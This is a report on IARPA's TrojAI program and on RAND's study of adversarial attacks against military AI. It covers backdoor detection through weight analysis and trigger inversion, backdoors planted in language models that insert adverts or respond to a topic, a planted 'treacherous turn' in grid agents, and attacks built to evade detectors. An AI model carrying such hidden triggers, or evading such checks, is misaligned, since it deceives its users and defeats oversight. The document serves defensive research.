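GARD's poisoning tests mostly assumed a defender who trains the model and can clean up the training data. The intelligence agencies expected to be in a weaker position. Their research agency, IARPA, ran a parallel program called TrojAI, in which researchers received finished models and had to identify the ones with backdoors. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, the same month DARPA published GARD's solicitation, and work began in 2020. The fullest account is the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). Reese was TrojAI's program manager and the other authors worked on the program, so the report is a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one.

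### Why inspect finished models

Because good models are expensive to train, organizations often buy them from vendors or download them from public collections, and seldom see the data behind them. Even those that train their own usually take some data from elsewhere. "The AI supply chain will probably always have holes," said Kiran Karra of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped to run TrojAI's tests. IARPA therefore left the inspection of training data largely outside TrojAI. Its fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) gives the program's aim as finding attacks in "a completed AI system" before anyone deploys it.

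IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The patch, which acts as the trigger, has to be rare in normal use so that users don't notice the errors, but the attacker can choose when to wear it.

Nobody in the program found a backdoor attack in real use. The researchers ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Others had found malicious models there, but these contained ordinary malicious code and no hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call the threat "real and strategic". Their evidence shows that backdoors are easy to plant and that attackers have reasons to do so. This justifies research but gives little indication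 of how common backdoors are.

### Thousands of models with known answers

Evaluators need to know which models have backdoors in order to test a detector. TrojAI's test team, which included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, produced 19,264 models for this purpose, about half with backdoors. They ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion parameters.

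The program ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model:

1. The test team trained clean and trojaned models and divided them into three sets.
2. It published the first set, with the answers, so that performers could develop their detectors.
3. Each performer packed its detector into a container and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the second set, which it kept secret, with no internet connection. It posted the score on a public leaderboard.
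5. The test team used the third set, also secret, to check whether performers had tuned their detectors to the second by submitting again and again.

NIST did not give performers copies of the secret models because a person might spot a backdoor by studying a model's outputs, and IARPA wanted software that worked without human help. This was stricter than GARD's practice of giving teams ample notice of each test. The restriction also seems to have worked. In a 2021 round on image classifiers, detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but they did no better on the second set than on the third, both of which were secret. The performers had overfitted to the published models but had not extracted the answers for the secret ones.

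The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers that recognized artificial traffic signs, with a colored polygon as the trigger. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one color, while others applied a color filter to the whole picture. To make a trigger selective in this way, the test team also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels, so the model learned not to misclassify a sign just because it had a polygon on it.

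Language tasks followed in 2021 and object detectors in 2022. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that animal while it still found the rest of the herd. The program then added malware detectors and agents that act in simple simulated worlds. One agent crossed a grid safely unless it saw five squares of lava in the shape of a cross, which made it walk into the lava. The program added large language models in April 2024, after Meta had released models that researchers could download and modify. Over the same period, the test team cut the number of published example models from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

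The test team also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI behaves well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. Ordinary training didn't produce one in the simple worlds they tried, but they could easily plant similar behavior as a backdoor.

### Scoring a detector

A detector estimates the probability that each model is trojaned. TrojAI first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

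Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being trojaned, and three clean models 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Its cross-entropy is 0.41. If it becomes overconfident and raises its top three probabilities from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.9999, 0.9995 and 0.999, the models stay in the same order. But its cross-entropy rises to 1.36, about twice that of guessing 0.5 for every model, because it is now nearly certain that one of the clean models is trojaned.

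This happened in practice, and performers spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty. The program eventually made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, this is true of 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 both before and after the change. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. One detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71 in an August 2020 round but a cross-entropy of 6.19.

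AUC doesn't show what share of a detector's alarms will be false, which matters to a buyer who has to accept or reject each model and will rarely encounter a trojaned one. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector would catch 9 trojaned models and raise 999 false alarms. About half the models in TrojAI's test sets had backdoors, which makes this problem easy to overlook.

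### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters without running the model on any input. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a simple version for image classifiers.

The last layer of such a network has a row of weights for each class. The network multiplies the features it finds in the picture by the weights in each row, adds up the results, and chooses the class with the highest total. In most of these networks, the features cannot be negative. The attacker's target class must have the highest total whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture, so training tends to raise the weights in its row.

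A detector can therefore average each row and look for one that stands out. If five classes have averages of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4, the gap between the two highest is 1.2 and the full range is 1.5. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap by the range. Here that gives 0.8, which is high enough to make the fifth class suspicious.

Other performers used machine learning to find the signs of a trojan. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley calculated statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and used them to train an ordinary classifier on models already labeled clean or trojaned. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on two malware rounds and on the first lava round. Another method used the 1,000 individual weights that best separated clean from trojaned models.

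Comparing individual weights across networks is difficult. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before but its weights are in a different order. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore have no weights that correspond. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this but discards each weight's original position. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 on one type of image classifier in TrojAI, where models typically shared a pretrained starting point.

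Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's software processed all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes. But the method needs a collection of similar models already labeled as clean or backdoored, and it can only flag a model as suspicious, without finding the trigger that would confirm a backdoor. ICSI also found that accuracy fell as models grew when the data and type of trigger stayed the same. A backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes, and the detector has more weights to search with no more examples to learn from.

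### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backward from the misbehavior to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, it goes roughly like this:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and pick a wrong answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Paste the same arbitrary pattern onto all of them.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the pattern so that the model moves toward the wrong answer, while keeping the pattern small.
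4. Repeat until the pattern works on nearly all the pictures or stops improving.
5. Do the same for other pairs of classes. If one pair needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

The defender is doing essentially what an attacker does to make an adversarial patch. The main difficulty is the number of searches, since a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of a true class and a wrong one. Purdue University's K-Arm method starts many searches and gives most of the computing time to those making progress, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Object detectors were harder to scan because the method also has to consider where each object is. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, but the rules allowed only ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds.

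A search for a trigger in text can't make small adjustments as it can with pixels, because a word can only be swapped for another word. Purdue's PICCOLO therefore replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and uses the gradient to adjust them a little at a time. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

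For large language models, Purdue researchers switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the planted response. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the one before. The researchers' BAIT method tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response to ordinary prompts. If the model then continues with the same words at high probability, whatever the prompt, BAIT has probably found the planted sentence.

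The table shows the best AUC Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. The scores come from different teams' chapters, so small differences between them mean little.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
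| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

The most informative comparison is between the two rounds on object detectors. The 2022 models came in two designs and used a single dataset, so a classifier could learn what a backdoor looked like in their weights. The 2023 models used several datasets and more varied designs. The score for weight analysis fell to 0.75, and the method based on individual weights did little better than chance, while trigger inversion performed almost as well as before.

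Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models of the later rounds. But it needs much more computation, and it works best when the trigger is small and always the same. It struggles when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger resembles normal data. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade it. Researchers at Indiana University developed GRASP, a backdoor method that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger and that evaded gradient-based searches. GARD's rule against new attacks would have discouraged this work.

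### Clean models that look trojaned

Detectors often flagged models that nobody had tampered with. A model may learn a shortcut from ordinary data, for example that a grassy background means a cow, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers called these weaknesses "natural trojans".

Johns Hopkins researchers looked for clean models with natural weaknesses that resembled backdoors. Their candidates were the clean models that at least half of the detectors got wrong, using the best detector from each performer. In 12 early rounds, these made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models. In several rounds, the candidates had received more adversarial training than other clean models, although the test team had tried to make its models resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would not mistake those examples for backdoors. The researchers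 did not establish that the training caused the false alarms, or that every candidate had a natural weakness.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural triggers. It first finds the internal features that normally distinguish, say, stop signs from speed limit signs. If a suspected trigger works mainly by changing those same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

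The researchers write in the final report's closing chapter that TrojAI "was able to overcome this challenge", but they also call false positives a persistent problem and list them for future work. The second description fits the evidence better. False positives matter more to someone investigating sabotage, who needs to know whether a person planted the weakness. A buyer deciding whether to deploy the model may want to reject it either way.

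### Detectors that worked on one kind of model

Even within image classification, a detector built for one round often did badly on the next. The test team ran detectors from three successive image rounds on models from all three rounds. Some of the Purdue group's later entries worked reasonably well on earlier rounds, but other teams' detectors scored well only on the round they were made for. Moving from images to language took a lot of new work, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Detectors were also very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

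One exception was a detector from the research institute SRI International, which examined which parts of an agent's surroundings affected its decisions. Trained on agents from the first lava world, it reached an AUC of 0.99 there and 0.98 in a second world with randomly placed lava, with no further tuning. Both worlds were simple grids, so moving between them is a smaller step than moving between images and text.

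Combining detectors also helped. For one image round, the test team fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three performers into a single classifier and got a cross-entropy of 0.15. Combining only one performer's detectors in the same way gave results at least 0.08 worse. This supports funding several teams with different methods, as IARPA did.

### Removing a backdoor

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and later added rounds on repairing models, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues also cite theoretical work on undetectable backdoors by Shafi Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair might remove backdoors that cannot be detected.

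TrojAI scored repairs by "fidelity":

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

A is the attack's success rate and C is the model's accuracy on normal inputs. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

One method, Selective Amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it can no longer perform its task and the backdoor no longer works. It then restores the task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labeled examples. SRI's method compares the network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects unusual activity. It scored 0.94 on image classifiers.

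Language models were much harder to repair. In December 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. This was a small improvement on NIST's example submission, which scored 0.45. For clean models, the first part of the formula counts as 1, so an entry that does nothing gets nearly full marks on them. Another entry cut the attack's success to 41% but reduced the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam to 25%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

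No method could guarantee that a repaired model was free of backdoors, so a buyer who repairs a suspicious model still has to decide whether to trust it.

### Why language models remain unsolved

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and an unsolved problem. The perfect scores of April 2024 do little to contradict this, because the test was easy. The secret set had only 12 models, and their triggers and responses were fixed phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer", which revealed the backdoor. BAIT also did well on a larger collection, averaging an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. But Purdue had prepared most of these models itself, and the planted responses were again fixed phrases.

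The test team then ran the four detectors that had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times or who targets a model with many users. On smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the weakness may be specific to large models or to the methods used on them.

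Later models had no fixed response to find. One answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. The trigger can also lack fixed wording. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University planted backdoors that responded to a topic, such as computer science. Even a fixed three-word trigger drawn from a 30,000-word vocabulary has 27 trillion possibilities, and a topic can appear in any number of sentences. TrojAI's models were also small compared with the leading commercial ones, and the program did not test advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models.

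### The public accounting

IARPA wanted "easily integrable software" that would detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before deployment. TrojAI fell short of this goal because its detectors were accurate mainly on the kinds of models they were built for. Reese and colleagues conclude that organizations should combine several protections, including records of a model's origin, testing by a dedicated team, and monitoring during use. They also recommend standard security tests for AI and a risk assessment before any deployment, much as in ordinary cybersecurity.

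TrojAI's scientific results were better. The headline of AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* quotes the program's manager, who made the claim while TrojAI was still running. The program produced many papers and helped build a field that barely existed when it began. But according to the final report, fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped.

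GARD's most lasting product is software, above all IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. TrojAI left behind its models, including more than 28,000 that were not included in the official rounds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers a collection of these extra models, with a warning that they "should not be considered high quality".

TrojAI has published a much more complete account of its results than GARD has. Outsiders can look up how a named team did in a given round, including where its method failed, and can download the training models and try to do better. No comparable public report on GARD's teams appears to exist.

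## How much these attacks matter to armed forces

Neither TrojAI's researchers nor the Pentagon's Adversarial AI Working Group had reported a real enemy attack, but both considered the threat serious. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas "most immediately affected" by attacks on AI. Skeptics accepted the laboratory results but doubted that an enemy would bother with such attacks when simpler methods were available.

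### Attacks with no realistic attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument about civilian systems in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Its co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They asked what real attacker would have to obey these rules.

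Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss one can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes too small for people to notice, and found none. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen. Spammers create their images from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite their code however they like, as long as it still works.

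Goodfellow and colleagues intended small changes to inputs as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems, but the solutions did not. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training survived many attempts to break it on handwritten digits, as long as the attacker kept to the agreed limit on the size of the changes. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and drew a random line across each digit, they typically needed about six tries to find an error.

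This is more a criticism of the research than a reassurance about the models, because an enemy who can change anything has more ways to fool a model than one limited to tiny changes. GARD partly addressed the criticism by requiring physical tests with visible patches.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, in a passage under his own name. They had argued that a defense makes a model less secure if it raises the model's ordinary error rate, because an attacker can wait for a mistake. Goodfellow replied that security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. A pattern that works on many models could be used wherever those models are, whereas a knocked-over sign affects only one junction.

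### RAND's scenario

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, applied the skeptical argument to military systems in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the study.

In their scenario, set in the near future, the US military ("Blue") is looking for a valuable enemy asset, and the enemy ("Red") wants to keep it hidden. Blue has three kinds of sensor:

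- cameras on aircraft
- synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a detailed image as the radar moves
- equipment that intercepts voice messages

Blue's analysts can look at only a small share of the data, so AI systems search all of it. Another program combines their detections, and people check what the software reports.

The team assumed that Red would have to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle or the radio signals it sends. It left out attacks in which Red breaks into Blue's network and alters the images there, because these depend on an ordinary cyberattack. An intruder with that much access could also do worse things than alter images.

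### How much secrecy helps

The first experiment measured how much Red needs to know. Blue's model classified 73% of unaltered CIFAR10 photographs correctly. Red attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using either Blue's own model or a substitute:

| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
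| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

CIFAR10 has ten kinds of object, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Even the attacker who knew nothing about Blue's model reduced its accuracy to nearly that level. When the images used to train Red's substitute were also blurred to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy was still only 20%.

Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to keep its weights and training data secret, but in their experiment, complete secrecy only reduced Blue's loss from 65 percentage points to 55. This supports Goodfellow's point about errors that many models share. The result may not apply to military systems, because Blue's model was small, with three layers, and Red could alter every pixel. The team also suspected that CIFAR10 is so uniform that any substitute trained on it ends up much like the target.

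They also tested a remedy for stolen weights. Blue could divide its training data into three parts, train a model on each, and keep two in reserve in case the third was stolen. But each model would then learn from less data, and its accuracy against an attacker with no knowledge would be 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model. By these figures, keeping models in reserve would raise Blue's accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points after a theft and lower it by 6 to 8 points the rest of the time.

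### A Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property in the high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, searched the video, and Red had full knowledge of all three.

When the team pasted the patches into images digitally, detection rates dropped to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches could still confuse the detectors from about 100 feet up, for example into reporting two objects instead of one. At greater heights, the patches stopped working because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. The study gives no success rates for the flights. The detectors were also fairly weak, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labeled the Jeep a building.

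Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which would rule out hiding anything mobile. This probably overstates the difficulty, which depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers, and therefore on the lens as well as the distance. A Jeep that spans 40 pixels from 400 feet would span less than one pixel from 25,000 feet through the same lens, so no detector could find it even without a patch. A military camera at that height needs a much more powerful lens, which also magnifies the patch.

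The flights provide evidence that a detector can sometimes recognize a vehicle in an image too coarse to show the pattern on it. The team therefore recommended running detectors on copies of each image at several sizes, or training one detector to work at the smallest size possible.

They also calculated that a patch that works in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for Blue to track the vehicle. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The failures would then come in bunches, perhaps when the vehicle turns, with longer gaps between them. (In GARD's driving simulator, a patch did disrupt the tracking of a pedestrian.)

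### Radar and voice messages

An attack on radar has to reflect or transmit radio energy. The team studied corner reflectors, which are cheap objects made of flat surfaces at right angles that send a radar pulse back to its source. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square meters.

In a simulation, placing a reflector at the center of each vehicle cut a detector's mean average precision from 0.57 to 0.32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors raised its score to 0.56, recovering 96% of the loss, which would have met GARD's final target for DFOM. But Blue had prepared for this exact reflector and position, and the team expected that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely.

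A reflector also makes a bright spot that draws attention. Red might do better with a transmitter that inserts false signals into the radar image, because it could deceive people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for Red to fool only the software. They did not assess transmitters in detail, but noted that Red would have to track Blue's radar very accurately to use one.

In the voice test, Red alters its own messages so that Blue's software cannot tell who is speaking. The team used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers:

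| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Noise computed with an attack by Carlini and Wagner | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by 10% badly reduced accuracy, and the change was too small for a listener to notice. This is the study's best evidence that crude methods can beat computed ones, but the comparison was unfair to the computed attack. Carlini and Wagner had designed it for a different task, making speech-to-text software transcribe the wrong words. The team confirmed that it could do this every time. In one clip, the software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

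The computed attack failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer attack, FAKEBOB, was made to fool speaker recognition and needs only query access. When played through the air, it succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests, typically in a quiet room with the loudspeaker and microphone close together. The team wrote that attacks of this kind "could be approaching operational relevance", which is less dismissive than the study's summary.

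### Combining the sensors

A patch that fools a camera doesn't affect a radar, so a system that compares several sensors should be harder to deceive. Zhang and colleagues argued this without testing it, and took their main example from a road accident.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems did not identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The team recommended software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes.

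Nobody had attacked the car, but an enemy who wants several sensors to fail at once can put paint and reflectors on one vehicle and keep its radio silent. GARD's tests of combined sensors gave mixed results.

### How far RAND's conclusion goes

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They wrote that older techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. These could include camouflage paint, nets and decoys, though the team didn't compare prices or test any of them against cameras. They supported their claim with measurements for voice messages, but relied mostly on argument for radar.

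The team studied only attacks that hide assets, partly because its sponsor preferred them, and left false alarms for later work. This gap is serious because most of the damage in GARD's street-level simulations came from false detections. Suppose Blue's analysts can check 200 alerts a day and the software normally produces 100. If Red's decoys or patches raise that to 1,000, four in five alerts go unchecked, and the real asset may be among them. The team answered that false alarms at least give Blue examples to retrain on.

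Their scenario also weakens their argument that Red should prefer methods that fool people too. People in it check only what the software reports, so unless Blue also makes spot checks, nobody looks at an object that the software misses, even one with a garish pattern.

How much a failure matters depends on what Red is hiding. If Blue is watching a truck constantly, finding it again after a few seconds is good enough. But if Blue gets only one image of a missile launcher before it moves, a single failure may be enough to keep it hidden. The Adversarial AI Working Group had similarly doubted that average success rates were always the right measure of risk.

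Other skeptics would put more effort into protecting the rest of the system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organizations can often manage the risk through the design of the system around a model. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker with access to a network will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI component more practical than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from a study of Air Force testing, calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. It also describes these attacks as "of high consequence", so its advice does not justify ignoring them. Cyber defense also doesn't help when an adversary paints a truck to fool a model, because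 the camera is working correctly when it records the paint.

### Tires, stripes and foam drones

Russia's war in Ukraine gives some evidence of how armies respond when the enemy uses machine vision. Around August 2023, Russia began covering parked bombers with old tires. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings.

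In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint on First World War warships, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI in the last part of its flight.

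Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explained that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images the model learned from. They work differently from an adversarial patch computed with a gradient, and painting them requires no knowledge of the model. He expected any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life" because Ukraine would retrain its models on thousands of images of striped trucks. Russia would then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Ukrainian forces have said they are continuously adapting.

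Nobody has published a measurement of how well the paint works. The Russian blogger doubted that it would affect modern AI in attack drones. The stripes also do little against thermal cameras, and they make a truck easier for a person to spot. That matters because remote operators were still flying the drones in July 2026, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine could also train its models to look for the stripes, but the models might then flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo.

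Decoys have a clearer effect, at least on costs. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russian foam or wooden drones with lenses that make them look like armed Shahed attack drones on radar. By media accounts, these decoys made up half of the swarms sent against Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $500,000 missile therefore costs more than 50 decoys do. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, also proposes using them against automated classifiers, but presents this as an idea, not an observed result.

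None of these accounts describes a pattern computed to defeat a particular model. If an army has used one in combat, its use is not widely known, and neither side would have much reason to publicize it.

The striped trucks count as an adversarial attack under some definitions but not others. They qualify under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Zhang and colleagues include only techniques based on AI, which makes the stripes ordinary camouflage. The trucks fit the skeptics' prediction that real attackers would choose something cheap and obvious. But they also suggest that GARD's supporters were right about one part of the threat, since the Russian army now appears to consider the enemy's AI worth fooling.

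### The lesson from wartime radar

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on AI to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. Both sides used technology they knew the enemy might overcome. The side that was quicker to notice that a device had failed and replace it had the advantage.

For AI, the team estimated that developing a software patch would take days to weeks, installing it would take hours, and training personnel in new procedures would take weeks. The team could not estimate how long the first step, noticing the attack, would take, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks the system's work.

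That first step may matter most. Suppose Red changes its pattern every 30 days, and Blue takes 20 days to notice each new one and 5 days to fix the model. Red's pattern then works for 25 days out of 30. Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce that to 21 days, but halving the time Blue takes to notice would reduce it to 15.

The comparison with radar is weakest here, because heavy jamming tends to be visible on an operator's screen, whereas a vehicle that a detector has missed leaves no sign that anything is wrong. The team acknowledged this problem and recommended that people monitor AI systems for patterns of failure. They were more optimistic about repairs, calling it "often trivial" to update a model against an attack once Blue has found it. That is true of one specific pattern, but the record of broken defenses suggests that Red could usually compute another.

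DARPA had wanted defenses that hold against whole classes of attack, whereas RAND assumed that some attacks would succeed and aimed to make each success brief. RAND's approach is more realistic given what GARD's defenses achieved, and it also covers attacks that no proof anticipated. But fast patching can't prevent the first use of an attack, which an enemy may save for the opening day of a war. To reduce that risk, Zhang and colleagues urged the Pentagon to test published attacks itself, in simulations or with real equipment. Later battlefield red-team programs took up this work.

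## Handover to the Pentagon's AI office and the programs that followed

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at a think-tank event on March 27, 2024, that some of the program's "tools and capabilities have been provided to CDAO", DefenseScoop reported. GARD was then in its last year. The Pentagon created CDAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces.

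Turek expected the office to adapt the tools to military needs and spread them through the department. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. The 2024 request raises the rough estimate of the program's total cost from $75 million to about $85 million.

The announcement was modest. ART and Armory were already free to download, so CDAO didn't need a handover to get them. Turek didn't list the tools the office had received or describe any plan to use them. The Department of Defense's article about the same event, *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), doesn't mention GARD.

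### JATIC, HEART and the evidence of adoption

CDAO's test program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), gives better evidence of a real transfer. It pays for software that military testers can use on AI models. A JATIC contract had supported Armory-library since 2023, before Turek spoke. IBM also worked with JATIC to build the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a short page about IBM's two libraries, HEART concentrates on military uses such as drones and surveillance. It also follows common open-source standards, so that testers can combine it with other kinds of checks. HEART could help testers repeat GARD's tests on military images, which GARD did not do.

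CDAO helped to adapt GARD's tools, but it is much harder to show that anyone in the armed forces uses them. No public document appears to identify a military system tested with HEART or Armory-library, an office that must use either tool before it buys a model, or a fielded system that includes a GARD defense. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep such things secret, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

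A later DARPA presentation supports this. In March 2025, a year after the handover, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian told prospective contractors that "no adequate techniques and tools" existed for future military teams to attack AI systems under operational conditions (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). The slide links to ART's documentation. Bastian was launching a new program and had a reason to stress the gap it would fill. He was also talking about field tests, which ART alone can't provide. Even so, his claim would be odd if GARD's tools were already in regular use for such attacks.

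### SABER and the attack on real vehicles

Bastian's program, SABER, is DARPA's most direct successor to GARD. It pays for a red team, a group with permission to act as the enemy, to attack vehicles that use AI. After five years of GARD, DARPA justified the new program on its *SABER* page by saying that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". RAND, by contrast, had concluded in 2022 that the risk was lower than academic research implied.

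DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a single 24-month phase for the SABER program, with proposals due in May 2025. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on February 1, 2026, and the contract tracker BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin on the same day. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and DARPA may have signed others.

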